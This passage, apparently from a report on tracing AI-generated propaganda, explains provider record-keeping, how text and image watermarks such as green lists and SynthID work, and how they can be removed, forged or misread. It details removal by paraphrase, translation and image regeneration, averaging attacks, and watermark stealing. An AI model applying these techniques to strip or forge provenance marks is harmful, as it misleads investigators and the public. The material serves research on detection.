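To trace an article to an account by searching for its text, a company must keep a copy of what its model wrote for every customer, including answers to medical questions and drafts of private letters. This mainly reduces the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. If the company deletes the copies after a month, it can't trace an article that investigators discover later. Anyone who can search the copies could also misuse them. A government could submit a dissident's anonymous essay, learn that a chatbot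 had helped to write it, and demand the account holder's name.

Storing sentence embeddings instead of the text protects users less than it may seem. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and colleagues used embeddings to recover the exact text of 92 percent of passages about two dozen words long.

### What the records leave out

After CopyCop switched to running Llama locally, no provider, including Meta, could see its prompts. Published cases therefore over-represent operators who still depend on commercial services. Anthropic also describes the cases it publishes as the most notable and novel ones, so their number and the countries involved are a poor guide to how common such campaigns are or where they come from.

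Operators who use several providers leave only part of the record with each. One Russian-linked user in OpenAI's February report asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini. The Bangladeshi operator probably took Claude's image prompts to another company's model, since Claude does not generate images. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could see the whole process, but they can fill some gaps by exchanging tips, as they did in the Kenya case.

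The account holder may also be a victim. Anthropic describes hackers who stole access keys for AI services and used one for about three weeks. Had they used it to write propaganda, the sign-up data would have pointed to the company they had robbed.

### When the investigator is also the target

A provider chooses which cases to publish, interprets its own evidence and rates its own confidence. In "Tech and Tariffs", OpenAI was also the target. From late 2025, a set of X accounts claimed that a ChatGPT breach had exposed their data and harmed their lives. OpenAI says the claims are entirely false and judges that the accounts likely belonged to the same network as the Chinese campaign.

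None of these accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the company's evidence for that link comes from public behaviour on X. The accounts that made the claims repeatedly reposted the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts, and accounts from both groups once quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it had been created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. These facts make a connection plausible, but accounts with different operators could have the same features if they had hired the same amplification service, as customers of one network did in the EEAS's example.

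OpenAI also has a commercial interest in how the public sees data centres. It acknowledges that the operators exploited existing concerns about electricity prices, and it rates the reach of "Tech and Tariffs" in the lowest of six categories. Those concessions make its account more credible, but its description of data centres as a foundation of US technological leadership deserves less weight than its evidence about the accounts.

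### What outsiders can check

The companies respond to such doubts by sharing indicators, such as domain names and account names, that let others look for the same operation. In the best example, the Burke case, OpenAI passed information to Meta, which found and removed seven Facebook accounts, nine pages and eight Instagram accounts. The operation had spent about $6,400 on advertising, paid mostly in dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. Meta then published its own indicators on GitHub.

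Meta's finding is partly independent of OpenAI's. OpenAI told Meta where to look, but Meta reached its conclusion about Russia with data from its own platforms. If OpenAI had been wrong about the accounts' origin, Meta would have been less likely to find links to Russia there. However, outsiders cannot inspect Meta's records either. Much of the press coverage is what Pamment and Smith would call inherited attribution. It repeats OpenAI's conclusion, so it adds no further support.

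Indicators are most useful for linking sites to one another. Anthropic published a sample of LKM's fake news sites, along with a hosting identifier they all shared. Researchers can check that identifier, look up whether the domains date from the same ten weeks of 2025, and compare the articles, some of which appeared within three minutes of each other. They need to do so soon because operators can replace domains, and Anthropic's report describes hackers whose AI agents automatically rebuilt tools that security software had detected. These checks could establish that the sites belong together, but not that the Claude account behind them belonged to LKM, because only Anthropic can see the records behind that finding.

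## How watermarks in text and images work

Provider records help only if the provider searches them. A watermark puts one fact from those records, that a certain company's model produced the content, into the content itself, so a detector can read it after the content leaves the company's servers. Unlike a leaked prompt, a watermark doesn't depend on someone making a mistake. An employee at Brightwater could delete every leaked prompt from the Courier's articles and still publish the watermark, because it consists of ordinary word choices spread through the text.

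### The green list

Many later text watermarks build on the design in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores to probabilities and draws one token at random. The watermark intervenes just before the draw:

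1. The software combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to start a pseudorandom number generator, a program that always produces the same random-looking numbers from the same starting point.
2. With these numbers it sorts the vocabulary into a green list, which contains a share γ of all tokens, and a red list, which contains the rest.
3. It adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token.
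4. The model draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

A δ of 2 makes a green token about 7.4 times as likely relative to a red one. If the model splits its probability evenly between "denied" and "rejected" after "The mayor", and only "rejected" is green, it will write "rejected" 88 percent of the time. But if "Obama" has a probability of 99.9 percent after "Barack", it keeps at least 99.3 percent even when it is on the red list. The watermark affects the text mainly where several tokens are plausible.

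The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. It rebuilds the green list for each position and counts how many tokens are on it. Someone who writes without knowing the lists will pick a green token with probability γ. For a text of T tokens, of which g are green, the detector calculates

z = (g − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here γT is the number of green tokens expected by chance, and the square root is the standard deviation of the green-token count. If γ is 0.25 and 45 percent of the tokens in a marked text are green, 200 tokens (about 150 English words) include 90 green ones instead of the expected 50, and z is 6.5. Fewer than one human text in a billion would score that high.

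Kirchenbauer and colleagues flagged texts with a z above 4, which corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. In one test, with a γ of 0.25, a δ of 2 and texts of about 200 tokens from a small open-weight model, the detector caught 99.4 percent of marked texts and flagged none of about 500 human ones. That sample is too small to demonstrate such a low false-positive rate, which instead comes from calculation. Being able to calculate the rate is the main argument for watermarks over detectors that judge style. A style detector's error rate is known only for the kinds of writing it has been tested on, whereas a watermark's rate follows from how the software makes the lists, so it should be the same for a Swahili blog as for an English newspaper.

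A detection is therefore about 30,000 times as likely in a text that carries the mark as in one that does not. That is close to the ratio of 50,000 for the shared advertising account in the invented case, but the watermark ratio concerns only whether the company's model was involved and does little to link two sites.

The calculation assumes that each token is an independent trial, which is false for repeated phrases. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that uses the name 30 times gets 30 green tokens from a single coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each pair of tokens only once.

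The detector misses texts in which the model had little choice of words. In the tests, these were typically passages memorised from the training data or templated text such as lists of times and dates. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) adds proofread texts, because only the corrections can carry a mark. A translation carries the full mark because the model chooses every word. This makes detection easier in campaigns such as CopyCop and Falsos Amigos, whose operators had models rewrite or translate whole articles.

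### Short posts

A 40-token post with the same 45 percent share has 18 green tokens where chance would give 10, and its z is only 2.9. Under the normal curve, about 1,750 of every million human posts would score at least as high, but the curve is inaccurate for such short texts, and an exact calculation gives about 4,700. A platform that flagged every post with a z of 2.9 or more would therefore wrongly accuse thousands of people per million human posts. At a threshold of 4, a 40-token post needs 21 green tokens to be flagged. False flags fall to about 175 per million, but the detector misses about four in five marked posts.

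The solution is to pool posts, since z grows with the square root of the number of tokens:

| Text | Tokens | Green by chance | Green found | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One post | 40 | 10 | 18 | 2.9 |
| One article | 200 | 50 | 90 | 6.5 |
| Twenty posts together | 800 | 200 | 360 | 13.1 |

The investigator has to choose which posts to pool without looking at their scores. Among 10,000 human posts, about 47 will have 18 or more green tokens by luck. Pooling 20 of those 47 would give a z of at least 13, although no model wrote any of them. The choice must rest on other evidence, such as a single account having published all the posts, or a group of accounts created in batches on the same dates, as in the network that Alethea described. For short posts, investigators can therefore read the watermark only after incidental traces have linked the accounts.

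Linking posts by mistake weakens the result. If a model wrote only ten of the 20 posts, z drops from 13 to 6.5, and if it wrote only two, z drops to 1.3. A high pooled score shows that some of the posts carry the mark, but not that all of them do or that one operator runs the accounts.

Campaign posts also contain repeated text. If half of the token pairs in the 20 posts are repeats and the detector counts each pair once, only 400 tokens remain and z is about 9. That is still ample for detection, but a campaign built around one slogan yields less evidence than its volume suggests.

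In the Rybar case, for example, the seven tweets that ChatGPT wrote in one reply might together have been long enough to check reliably for a watermark, but an investigator would first have had to suspect that the accounts involved were connected.

The European Union's code of practice on marking AI-generated content requires watermarks only in free-form text of more than 200 tokens, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Most social media posts are shorter than that, although a company that marks everything its model writes will mark them too.

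### Tournament sampling

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, replaces the bonus for green tokens with a contest between candidates. According to *MirrorMark* (2026), the software draws a large set of candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, pairs them at random and runs several elimination rounds. In each round, a function of the key and the preceding tokens gives every token in the vocabulary a value, and the candidate with the higher value in each pair advances. The winner of the last round becomes the next token. Anthropic says Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text.

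*Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) gives the default as 30 rounds, which would require more than a billion candidates per token. The software can avoid drawing them, because a short formula from *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (2026) gives the effect of each round when the values are 0 or 1:

new probability = old probability × (1 + the token's value − the average value)

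The average weights each token's value by its old probability. Suppose the model gives "denied" 60 percent and "rejected" 40 percent. The four combinations of values are equally likely:

| Value of "denied" | Value of "rejected" | Probability of "rejected" after one round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40% |
| 1 | 1 | 40% |
| 0 | 1 | 64% |
| 1 | 0 | 16% |

The mean of the last column is 40 percent, the original probability. Researchers call the method non-distortionary because this holds for any number of rounds, a theorem restated in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026). The green list does not preserve the average. With half the vocabulary green and a δ of 2, it would raise the average probability of "rejected" to about 43 percent. PPC Land reports that users rated marked and unmarked replies equally well in a comparison of nearly 20 million live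 replies from Google's Gemini.

The detector recalculates the values of the tokens that appear in the text. In human writing they average 0.5. In marked text, the expected value in the first round is ½ + ¼ × the probability that two random draws from the model would differ. For the choice between "denied" and "rejected", that probability is 48 percent, so the expected value is 0.62. When the model is 99 percent certain of a word, the expected value is 0.505, which is almost no signal. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains that later rounds add less and less signal because fewer distinct candidates survive. SynthID-Text can therefore weight the early rounds more heavily.

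There are two ways to turn the values into a verdict. *TextSeal* (2026) uses a z-score like the one for green lists, so its false-positive rate can be calculated. Google's toolkit also offers a trained detector, and Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* explains that each watermarking configuration needs its own detector. According to Computing's *Google open sources SynthID AI watermarking toolkit*, the trained detector can give three answers, including one for uncertain cases. Because it learns from sample texts, its false-positive rate has to be measured, and the measurement may not hold for texts unlike the samples.

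### What "cryptographic" means

"Non-distortionary" describes an average over all possible keys, but a company uses one key or a few. With a fixed key, the same preceding words always favour the same next word, and an outsider can look for that pattern. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) reports a test that involves prompting a model to make the same choice many times after different controlled contexts and checking whether its preference shifts with the context. The test does not require the key, and it clearly detected SynthID-Text on Gemma-7B, one of Google's open-weight models.

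Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2024), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, set a stricter standard, requiring that no efficient program without the key can distinguish marked from unmarked text, even if it can query the model freely. In their scheme, the random numbers that choose the words come from a keyed function. The function takes a new starting point from the text only after enough unpredictable choices have accumulated, so the same starting point almost never occurs twice. Anyone who could spot the watermark without the key could also tell the function's output from true randomness. Christ and colleagues show that this is infeasible if one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Nearly all cryptographers believe they do, but nobody has proved it.

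The proof guarantees that the watermark does not harm the text, since any noticeable harm would be a way to detect it. It does not establish that the mark survives editing, who used the model, or whether the company that holds the key reports its readings honestly.

If a watermark is truly undetectable, nobody without the key can confirm that a company marks its text as promised. Even watermarks that can in principle be detected without the key are difficult to confirm. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, ran the published test on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked, and detected no mark in any of ten configurations. Experiments on an open-weight model revealed a possible reason. SynthID-Text leaves a word unmarked if the few tokens before it have already appeared before an earlier word. The test asks the model to repeat a passage from the prompt, so it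 fails if the software also counts tokens in the prompt. It is unknown whether Claude's software does this.

Desyatirikov then redesigned the test. In the new version, Claude Fable's preference for one word over others shifted by up to 57 percentage points depending on the last digit of a number placed before it, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet marked. But Fable refused 44 percent of the requests, and the refusals were concentrated on certain digits, so the result was inconclusive under rules fixed in advance. The same kind of prompt also produced a 59-point shift in an unmarked open-weight model. After Anthropic began marking the other two Claude models, one of them developed a shift as large as Fable's with no refusals, which makes a watermark the more likely explanation.

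The schemes described so far use one secret key to write and read the mark. A company can't publish that key, because anyone who had it could mark their own text. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) separates the two functions with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check with a matching public key. The model writes an opening passage normally, and the software signs it. The software then hides the signature in the following text, one bit (a 0 or a 1) at a time. For each bit, it redraws a short group of tokens until a fixed calculation on the group gives the required value.

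Anyone could then verify the mark without trusting the company's detector, but the text would have to be long. A common type of signature has 512 bits. If each bit took four tokens, to use an illustrative figure, the signature would need more than 2,000 tokens, not counting any extra bits to correct errors. That might work for a long article, but not for a Facebook comment.

### Images and video

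Image watermarks usually change the pixels, because a picture has no sequence of word choices in which to hide a signal. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system Google uses for its AI-generated pictures, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder makes small changes throughout a finished image, and the decoder examines any image and returns a score for whether the mark is present. Because the encoder works on finished images, one system can mark the output of every image model the company runs.

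Developers train the encoder and decoder together. The training penalises the decoder for missing marked images and for flagging unmarked ones, and limits how visibly the encoder can alter an image. The training software applies random edits such as cropping, compression and colour changes to marked images before they reach the decoder, so the encoder learns to make marks that survive them. A stronger mark survives more edits but is easier to see, and a longer hidden message makes a mark both easier to see and less likely to survive editing.

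Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a variant for outside partners, on 10,000 photographs. They applied 30 kinds of edits and set the threshold so that the decoder flagged 0.1 percent of unmarked images on average, even under the harshest edits. Meta's WAM performed best overall among the competing methods.

| Edits | SynthID-O detects | WAM detects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| All kinds, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
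| All kinds, greatest strength | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Several edits combined, greatest strength | 98.06% | 55.96% |

These figures come from the system's developers and cover everyday edits, not deliberate attempts to remove the mark. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that perfect security is impossible.

Here the false-positive rate does not follow from a formula, because nobody can calculate how a neural network will score every unmarked picture. The developers instead compare an image with a large collection of pictures known to be unmarked:

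p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + size of the collection)

If nine of 9,999 unmarked pictures score at least as high as the suspect image, p is 0.001. A collection of that size cannot give a p below 0.0001, and the p-value is valid only if the suspect image is of the same kind as the pictures in the collection. As with text, testing several items gives stronger evidence than testing one. If five of the Courier's 50 pictures test positive at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the probability of that many by chance is about two in a billion, provided that the errors are independent, which they may not be if all 50 pictures have the same unusual style.

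Images with little variation in colour are hard to watermark invisibly. Gowal and colleagues list logos with a few uniform colours among the difficult cases, and mention leaving nearly uniform images unmarked. This makes watermarks less reliable for logos, which fake news sites often need and which the operators of Falsos Amigos made with DALL-E.

For video, Google applies a similar mark to every frame, according to Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024). A short clip contains hundreds of frames, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of separate pictures. The sound has its own mark, and PPC Land notes that Google's checker may detect it in ten seconds of the audio and find none in the pictures. An investigator could use such a result to identify real footage with a synthetic voice-over.

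### Payload

With the watermarks described so far, a detector can tell only whether the mark is present. A watermark can also carry a payload, which is a hidden message the detector can read, such as a model's version number or a customer's account number. The payload's length depends on how many models or customers it has to distinguish. Four bits are enough for 16 models. Distinguishing 100 million users takes 27 bits, because 26 bits allow only 67 million different numbers.

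SynthID-O, an image watermark, has a 136-bit payload, enough to store a 27-bit number five times. Gowal and colleagues say that a company offering the watermark as a service has to use the payload to tell its customers apart. PPC Land reports that OpenAI began to apply SynthID to its images in May 2026. Finding the mark therefore no longer proves that Google's models made a picture, and identifying the company requires either the payload or a separate detector for each company.

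Text has much less room for a message than an image does. In one of the green-list tests, with half the vocabulary green, about 80 percent of the tokens in marked texts were green. To encode a message, the software can assign each token to one bit, favouring green tokens for a 1 and red tokens for a 0. The detector then decides each bit by majority vote. At that rate, with 19 tokens per bit, it reads all 27 bits of a message correctly about 96 percent of the time. This takes 513 tokens of text, whereas a yes-or-no mark of the same strength would need only 45 to reach a z of 4.

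*Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark that uses the available text more efficiently. It randomly splits the vocabulary once for each bit of the message and favours tokens that fall on the correct side of many splits at once, so each token carries a little evidence about every bit. In texts of 250 to 350 tokens, it outperformed the earlier methods tested for longer messages of 32 and 64 bits.

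Gloaguen and colleagues also criticise how researchers usually evaluate such schemes. A decoder that only reads messages will extract a number from any text, even one a person wrote, and that number may belong to a real customer. The remedy is to add check bits, which rarely match by chance. Twenty check bits reduce the risk to about one in a million, but increase the payload from 27 to 47 bits.

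Codes in text are also fragile. After 10 percent of the words were changed, none of the tested methods recovered a whole 32-bit message. The best method read about 71 percent of the bits correctly, but if errors are independent, the chance of reading all 32 correctly is about 1 in 66,000. Pooling would also help here. A majority vote across 51 articles from one account, all edited this much, would recover the full message about 97 percent of the time. The investigator would first need reason to believe that the articles came from one account.

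### One key for each user

Instead of hiding a number, a company could give every user a different key and test a suspect text against all of them. With 100 million keys, a threshold of 4 would match any human text to about 3,000 users by chance. To keep the risk of even one false match at 1 percent, each test's false-positive rate must be no higher than one in 10 billion. A typical text with 45 percent green tokens then needs about 220 tokens to pass, and testing it against every key takes about 22 billion checks. This is practical for one article under investigation, but not for every post on a platform.

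*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) treats tracing as a formal problem. Tracing checks users one by one and may need more text than detecting a mark. The paper also considers users who collude by mixing their outputs, as Brightwater's three employees could do if each generated a third of every article from their own account. Cryptographers call this problem traitor tracing, a name that comes from the search for subscribers who leaked pay-television keys. Special codes can identify a colluder without accusing an innocent user, as long as the number of colluders stays below a set limit. But the code's length grows with the square of that limit, and text has little room for a long code.

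A per-user code could also link sites without identifying who runs them. If articles from the Courier and the Tribune contained the same code, they would have come from one account. The code would link the sites as a shared advertising account does, except that the operator could not see it or leave it out.

It would do the same to everyone else. In the previous section, the danger to a dissident's anonymity came from the company's stored copies of an essay. The company can delete those copies, but a code inside the published essay remains readable as long as the key exists. Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the conversation.

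| Payload | Level of attribution | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| None (yes or no) | Content, and the company if it alone uses the key | The key |
| Model identifier | Model | The key and the list of identifiers |
| Per-user code | Account | The key and the company's customer records |

No watermark payload identifies the operator or the sponsor. If the Courier's articles had carried a per-user code, it would have led to an account opened with a throwaway email address.

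### Who can run the detectors

For every scheme now in wide use, the company that made the model or the watermark holds the key and decides who may use the detector. Anyone can ask Gemini, Google Search or Chrome to check an image or video for SynthID, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. But no public tool could check text from the Gemini models that Google hosts, according to an August 2026 reply on Google's developer forum. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a text detector in private preview, open to regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and similar organisations.

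Outsiders usually see a watermark detector's verdict but not its score. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) notes that Google's detectors return only a yes-or-no answer. An investigator with 20 short posts therefore can't add up their scores and would have to submit the posts as one document, which loses some evidence. In Hugging Face's example settings for SynthID-Text, each token's value depends on the four tokens before it, so the detector can't use the first four tokens of each post. With 20 posts of 40 tokens each, that is 80 of the 800 tokens.

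## Removing, forging and misreading watermarks

The detection rates given so far are for content that has changed little since the model generated it. Many operators change their material before publishing it, and each change to a text removes part of the signal the detector counts.

### Editing and paraphrasing text

In the green-list design, the previous token determines which tokens are green, so replacing one token affects the detector's check of both that token and the next. If someone replaces a share r of the tokens at random, a pair of neighbours remains unchanged with probability (1 − r)², and the expected z-score shrinks by the same factor. SynthID-Text is more fragile to token replacement. In Hugging Face's example settings, a token's value survives only if that token and the four before it are unchanged, which has probability (1 − r)⁵.

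The table applies this to the 200-token article with a z of 6.5, and to 25 such articles from one site.

| Tokens replaced | Green-list pairs that survive | z, one article | z, 25 articles pooled | SynthID-Text values that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.5 | 33 | 100% |
| 10% | 81% | 5.3 | 26 | 59% |
| 20% | 64% | 4.2 | 21 | 33% |
| 30% | 49% | 3.2 | 16 | 17% |
| 50% | 25% | 1.6 | 8 | 3% |

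At a threshold of 4, a single article becomes undetectable once an editor has changed a little over a fifth of its tokens. The whole site stays detectable even with half its tokens changed, as long as the articles belong together.

Word replacements damage a watermark most when they are spread evenly through the text. Human editors usually do less damage with the same number of changes, because they rewrite a headline and a few sentences and leave other paragraphs alone. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested heavier rewriting in a second paper, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023). After people had thoroughly paraphrased marked text, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to find the mark at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. Paraphrasers tend to leave fragments of the original wording, and these add up over a long text.

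Software can rewrite every sentence, however much text there is. PPC Land reports that research from August 2025 found SynthID-Text much weaker after paraphrasing, copy-and-paste edits, or translation into another language and back.

### Translation

Translation damages a text watermark more than editing does because it replaces nearly every word. When Google DeepMind (2024) extended SynthID to text, it acknowledged that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence score.

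*Uncovering the Hidden Threat of Text Watermarking from Users with Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Al Ghanim, Xue and colleagues, 2025) measured how translation affects four watermarks in English, Arabic, Chinese and Indonesian. Open-weight models wrote marked text in one language, and separate software translated it into another. Before translation, the detectors separated marked from unmarked text well. Afterwards, the green-list method's AUC fell as low as 0.55, barely better than guessing, for translation between Arabic and English. A variant that uses one fixed green list for every position fell to 0.57. A third method, which looks back over several tokens as SynthID-Text does in its example settings, did badly in every language pair. The study did not test SynthID-Text itself.

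The fourth watermark, XSIR, is designed to survive translation by putting words with the same meaning in different languages on the same list. It held up better, but still lost much of its signal in Chinese and Arabic. Its word groups come from a dictionary and contain more English words than words from other languages. Al Ghanim and colleagues suggest translating a suspect text into English before running the XSIR detector. This would not work for an ordinary green list, because the translator, not the original model, would have chosen the English words. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) adds that tests in English alone can hide such problems, since languages differ in script, word forms and how software splits them into tokens.

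Many documented campaigns translate their text. A watermark survives if the marked model does the translating, as it would have in CopyCop's articles or the Burke comments, but disappears if an operator drafts with a marked model and then translates with a different tool. That could have happened on the Armenian-language sites with mixed-alphabet words, where software had apparently translated Russian text, although nobody knows whether a model wrote the Russian drafts.

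### Regenerating images

Everyday handling does little harm to image watermarks. In the summer of 2026, a picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread on Reddit and X. The fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID mark in it, which had survived screenshots across platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. Despite that title, SynthID had already helped in January to expose a fake picture of the arrest of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, as The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) noted.

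PPC Land explains that Google's SynthID detects a watermark and reads its payload separately, so damage to a picture can make the payload unreadable while the mark is still detectable. Since OpenAI also uses SynthID, an investigator could then know that AI was involved without knowing which company's AI it was.

Regeneration is a harsher test, in which another image model redraws the picture so that it looks almost the same but has new pixels. *PP-Mark* (2026) proposes a new watermark and compares it with older ones after regeneration and after an attack that estimates a watermark's pattern by averaging over marked images. The figures are the shares of marked images that the detectors still caught.

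| Watermark | Mild regeneration | Strong regeneration | Averaging attack, strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvisMark | 1% | 2% | 100% |
| Stable Signature | 4% | 3% | 17% |
| TrustMark | 85% | 39% | 96% |
| Tree-Ring | 95% | 93% | 3.5% |
| PP-Mark | 98% | 98% | 96% |

InvisMark is vulnerable to regeneration, and Tree-Ring to averaging. InvisMark adds faint changes to a finished picture, and regeneration redraws such details. Tree-Ring shapes the picture from the start of generation, including which objects appear and where, and a regenerated near-copy keeps that layout. But Tree-Ring's pattern is the same in every image, so averaging many images reveals it, whereas InvisMark's pattern changes with the content. PP-Mark did well against both attacks, but its own developers ran the tests. The review *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) warns against treating resistance to compression,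 editing and regeneration as one property.

### How well SynthID resists removal

The independent evidence on SynthID, Google's deployed image watermark, is mixed. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* reports that a removal tool called UnMarker worked more than half the time across several systems, including SynthID. *MarkNull* (2026) found that the marks on 20 pictures made with Google's Imagen 3 withstood a simple attack but not more advanced ones. Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026) has a more favourable title, though it includes the caveat that the watermark doesn't solve AI misinformation.

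The tests also share a measurement problem, because Google does not release the detector. *MarkNull* checked its results by asking the Gemini chatbot, which for a time gave every later file in a chat the same result as the first. If any of the 20 pictures were checked in the same chat before Google fixed this fault in July 2026, the results for the later ones could be wrong.

A third claim comes from Alosh Denny, an independent developer who analysed about 123,000 Gemini images and reported a 91 percent drop in one statistical feature of the mark. This figure measures the signal Denny believed to be the watermark and doesn't establish that Google's detector would miss the altered images. PPC Land reports that nobody has replicated the work and that Google has published no response, but AI Productivity reports that Google disputes the claim.

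Removing marks "more than half the time" is also of limited use to a campaign that publishes many pictures. An operator who publishes 50 pictures has to clean all of them, since one surviving mark is enough to show that the site uses AI. Even if removal worked 90 percent of the time, the chance of cleaning all 50 would be about 0.5 percent. Public detectors make the operator's task easier, because the operator can check each picture before posting it. Google can respond by retraining its decoder to recognise altered marks without changing the encoder, so a later check may find a mark that an earlier one missed.

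### The impossibility argument

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that no watermark can be strong, meaning that nobody with limited computing power could remove it without clearly damaging the content. Their argument applies to text and images, and has four premises:

1. **Someone can judge quality.** The attacker can tell whether an altered version is still as good a response to the same request. Another model can do the judging.
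2. **Small changes often preserve quality.** The attacker can alter a small part of the output at random, and a fair share of the altered versions are as good as before.
3. **Small changes reach everywhere.** If the attacker makes enough changes and keeps only the good ones, the result can be almost any good response, and it no longer depends on the starting point.
4. **The detector rarely flags unmarked content.**

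By the third premise, the final version is in effect a random good response, chosen without the key and independent of the marked original. If the detector still flagged such versions, it would also flag many unmarked good responses, which the fourth premise rules out. The attacker needs neither the key nor any knowledge of the scheme, so improving the scheme does not prevent the attack.

The third premise, that small changes link all good versions of an article, is the easiest to doubt. Nobody can check it, and a tightly argued text may have few good versions that are only a small change away. But the attacker doesn't need to reach every version, only to keep making changes until too little of the mark remains. Zhang and colleagues removed three published text watermarks this way with minor loss of quality. The first premise, that the attacker can judge quality, depends on the task. A weak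 model may be unable to judge a mathematical proof, but propaganda for a fake news site has to meet a much lower standard. Zhang and colleagues expect both judging and altering to become easier as models improve.

The argument concerns what a determined attacker can do, with little about how much effort that takes. The usual reply is that making removal harder still catches careless people. Whoever made the McConnell picture apparently didn't try to remove its mark, and operators who leave their prompts in dozens of articles are unlikely to check for a signal they can't see. The reply is weaker for automated campaigns, because a removal step needs no further attention once it is in the script. But an operator with an unmarked model good enough to rewrite every article could often have used it to write them in the first place. A text watermark therefore mostly catches people who don't know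 about it or who want the quality of a marked commercial model.

Removing a watermark may leave traces of its own. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) examined six ways of removing image watermarks and found that each introduced a separate detectable signal, whether or not the original detector still worked. Such a signal would be good evidence that somebody tried to hide the image's origin, since honest users seldom have a reason to do so, but it would not show whose watermark had been there. Later removal tools may also not leave this signal, because developers can try to suppress it once they know about it.

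### Forged marks

Forging a watermark means putting a company's mark on something its model did not make. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, forged green-list text watermarks. By studying a marked model's answers, they learned enough about its word preferences to produce text that passed as marked in over 80 percent of attempts, for under $50.

Forging an image watermark can take far fewer samples, and *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) describes doing it with a single marked picture. This works because many decoders check only whether a mark is present, not whether it belongs to the picture. Some systems that tie the mark to the content were almost immune, but others were not. The method cannot copy marks that are part of the composition, as Tree-Ring's are, but *Rethinking Forgery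 Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) explains that attackers can forge those using a substitute model. It also found that the forged pictures have geometric distortions, so a check before the normal detection step could catch them without any change to the watermark. Nobody has independently shown that forgery works against SynthID, although Denny's claimed analysis would make it possible.

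An easier way to forge evidence is to edit watermarked text, which requires no knowledge of the key. Any watermark that survives honest editing also survives this kind of edit. Suppose a watermarked article in the Courier says that the mayor "denied" taking bribes, and somebody changes the word to "admitted". The edit affects two of the 200 token pairs, and z stays at about 6.5. The detector would still correctly find that a model wrote most of the article, but a reader could conclude that the model wrote the false confession.

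Watermark designs that aim to prevent forgery bind the mark to the content. *MetaSeal* (2025) does this cryptographically, so a mark copied from one picture to another would fail the check, and only the holder of the private key could make a new one. *PP-Mark* is also designed so that anyone can verify the mark. It is difficult to decide which changes should count as new content. Ordinary compression breaks a binding that is too strict, but if the binding is too loose, a forger can change a small but decisive detail and the mark will still pass.

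Forgery makes a watermark weaker evidence for an accusation. Without forgery, a text detector with a threshold of 4 has a likelihood ratio of about 30,000. If forgers put the mark on one unmarked text in 1,000, the ratio drops to just under 1,000. Forgers have most reason to mark items that would cause a scandal, so the relevant rate is the one among disputed items, which could be much higher. If that rate were one in 20, the ratio would be about 20.

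A forged watermark would wrongly implicate a company's model, and if it contained a per-user code, it would also implicate a particular customer. The company could search its records for a matching output. If the records are complete and contain no match, the mark was probably forged, but the accused customer would have to trust the company's search.

### Genuine photographs with a valid mark

A watermark can mislead even if nobody has removed or forged it. Many AI tools edit existing photographs, and those that watermark their output mark the edited photographs too. *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI*, from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports that, according to Google, a SynthID mark cannot show whether AI created a whole picture or modified an existing one.

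A clear example comes from the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. A widely shared picture, which some media outlets also published, showed an American pilot kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from his jet. The pilot seemed to have only four fingers on each hand, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found a SynthID mark. But the event appears to have been real, as Gkogkou and FitzPatrick, in *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war*, explain:

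- A video of the same scene had circulated since 2 March, and satellite imagery confirmed the location.
- Reports that day said that Kuwait had mistakenly shot down three American warplanes.
- AFP found an earlier version on Telegram that matched the picture exactly, except that it was blurry. Verification tools judged this version to be real.

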